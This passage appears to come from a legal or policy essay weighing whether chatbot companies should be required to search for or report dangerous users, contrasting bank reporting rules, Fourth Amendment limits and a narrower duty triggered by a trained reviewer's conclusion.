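One remedy is to copy the rules for banks, which must look for suspicious payments as well as report them, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by not looking. This would be difficult for chatbots in the United States because if the government ordered companies to search every chat for crimes, courts might treat the companies as its agents and apply the Fourth Amendment to the searches. Banks largely avoid this problem because of *Miller*, but after *Chatrie* courts are less likely to treat chats like bank records. A duty to search would also outlaw services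 built so that the provider cannot read what users write.

A narrower duty would do less damage. A legislature could require a report only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious and credible danger to other people, whether or not an attack is imminent. It could protect companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes, both in reporting and in failing to report, so that they would have no reason to report everyone. Managers would not be allowed to overrule the reviewer's conclusion, as British Columbia alleges happened at OpenAI.

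Companies would still have some incentive to avoid employing reviewers, but they also need them for tasks such as stopping fraud and correcting wrongful bans. A provider that cannot read its users' chats would have nothing to report. It could still comply with the part of Bill C-34 that requires an interruption, because software can direct a user to a crisis line without the company seeing what the user wrote.
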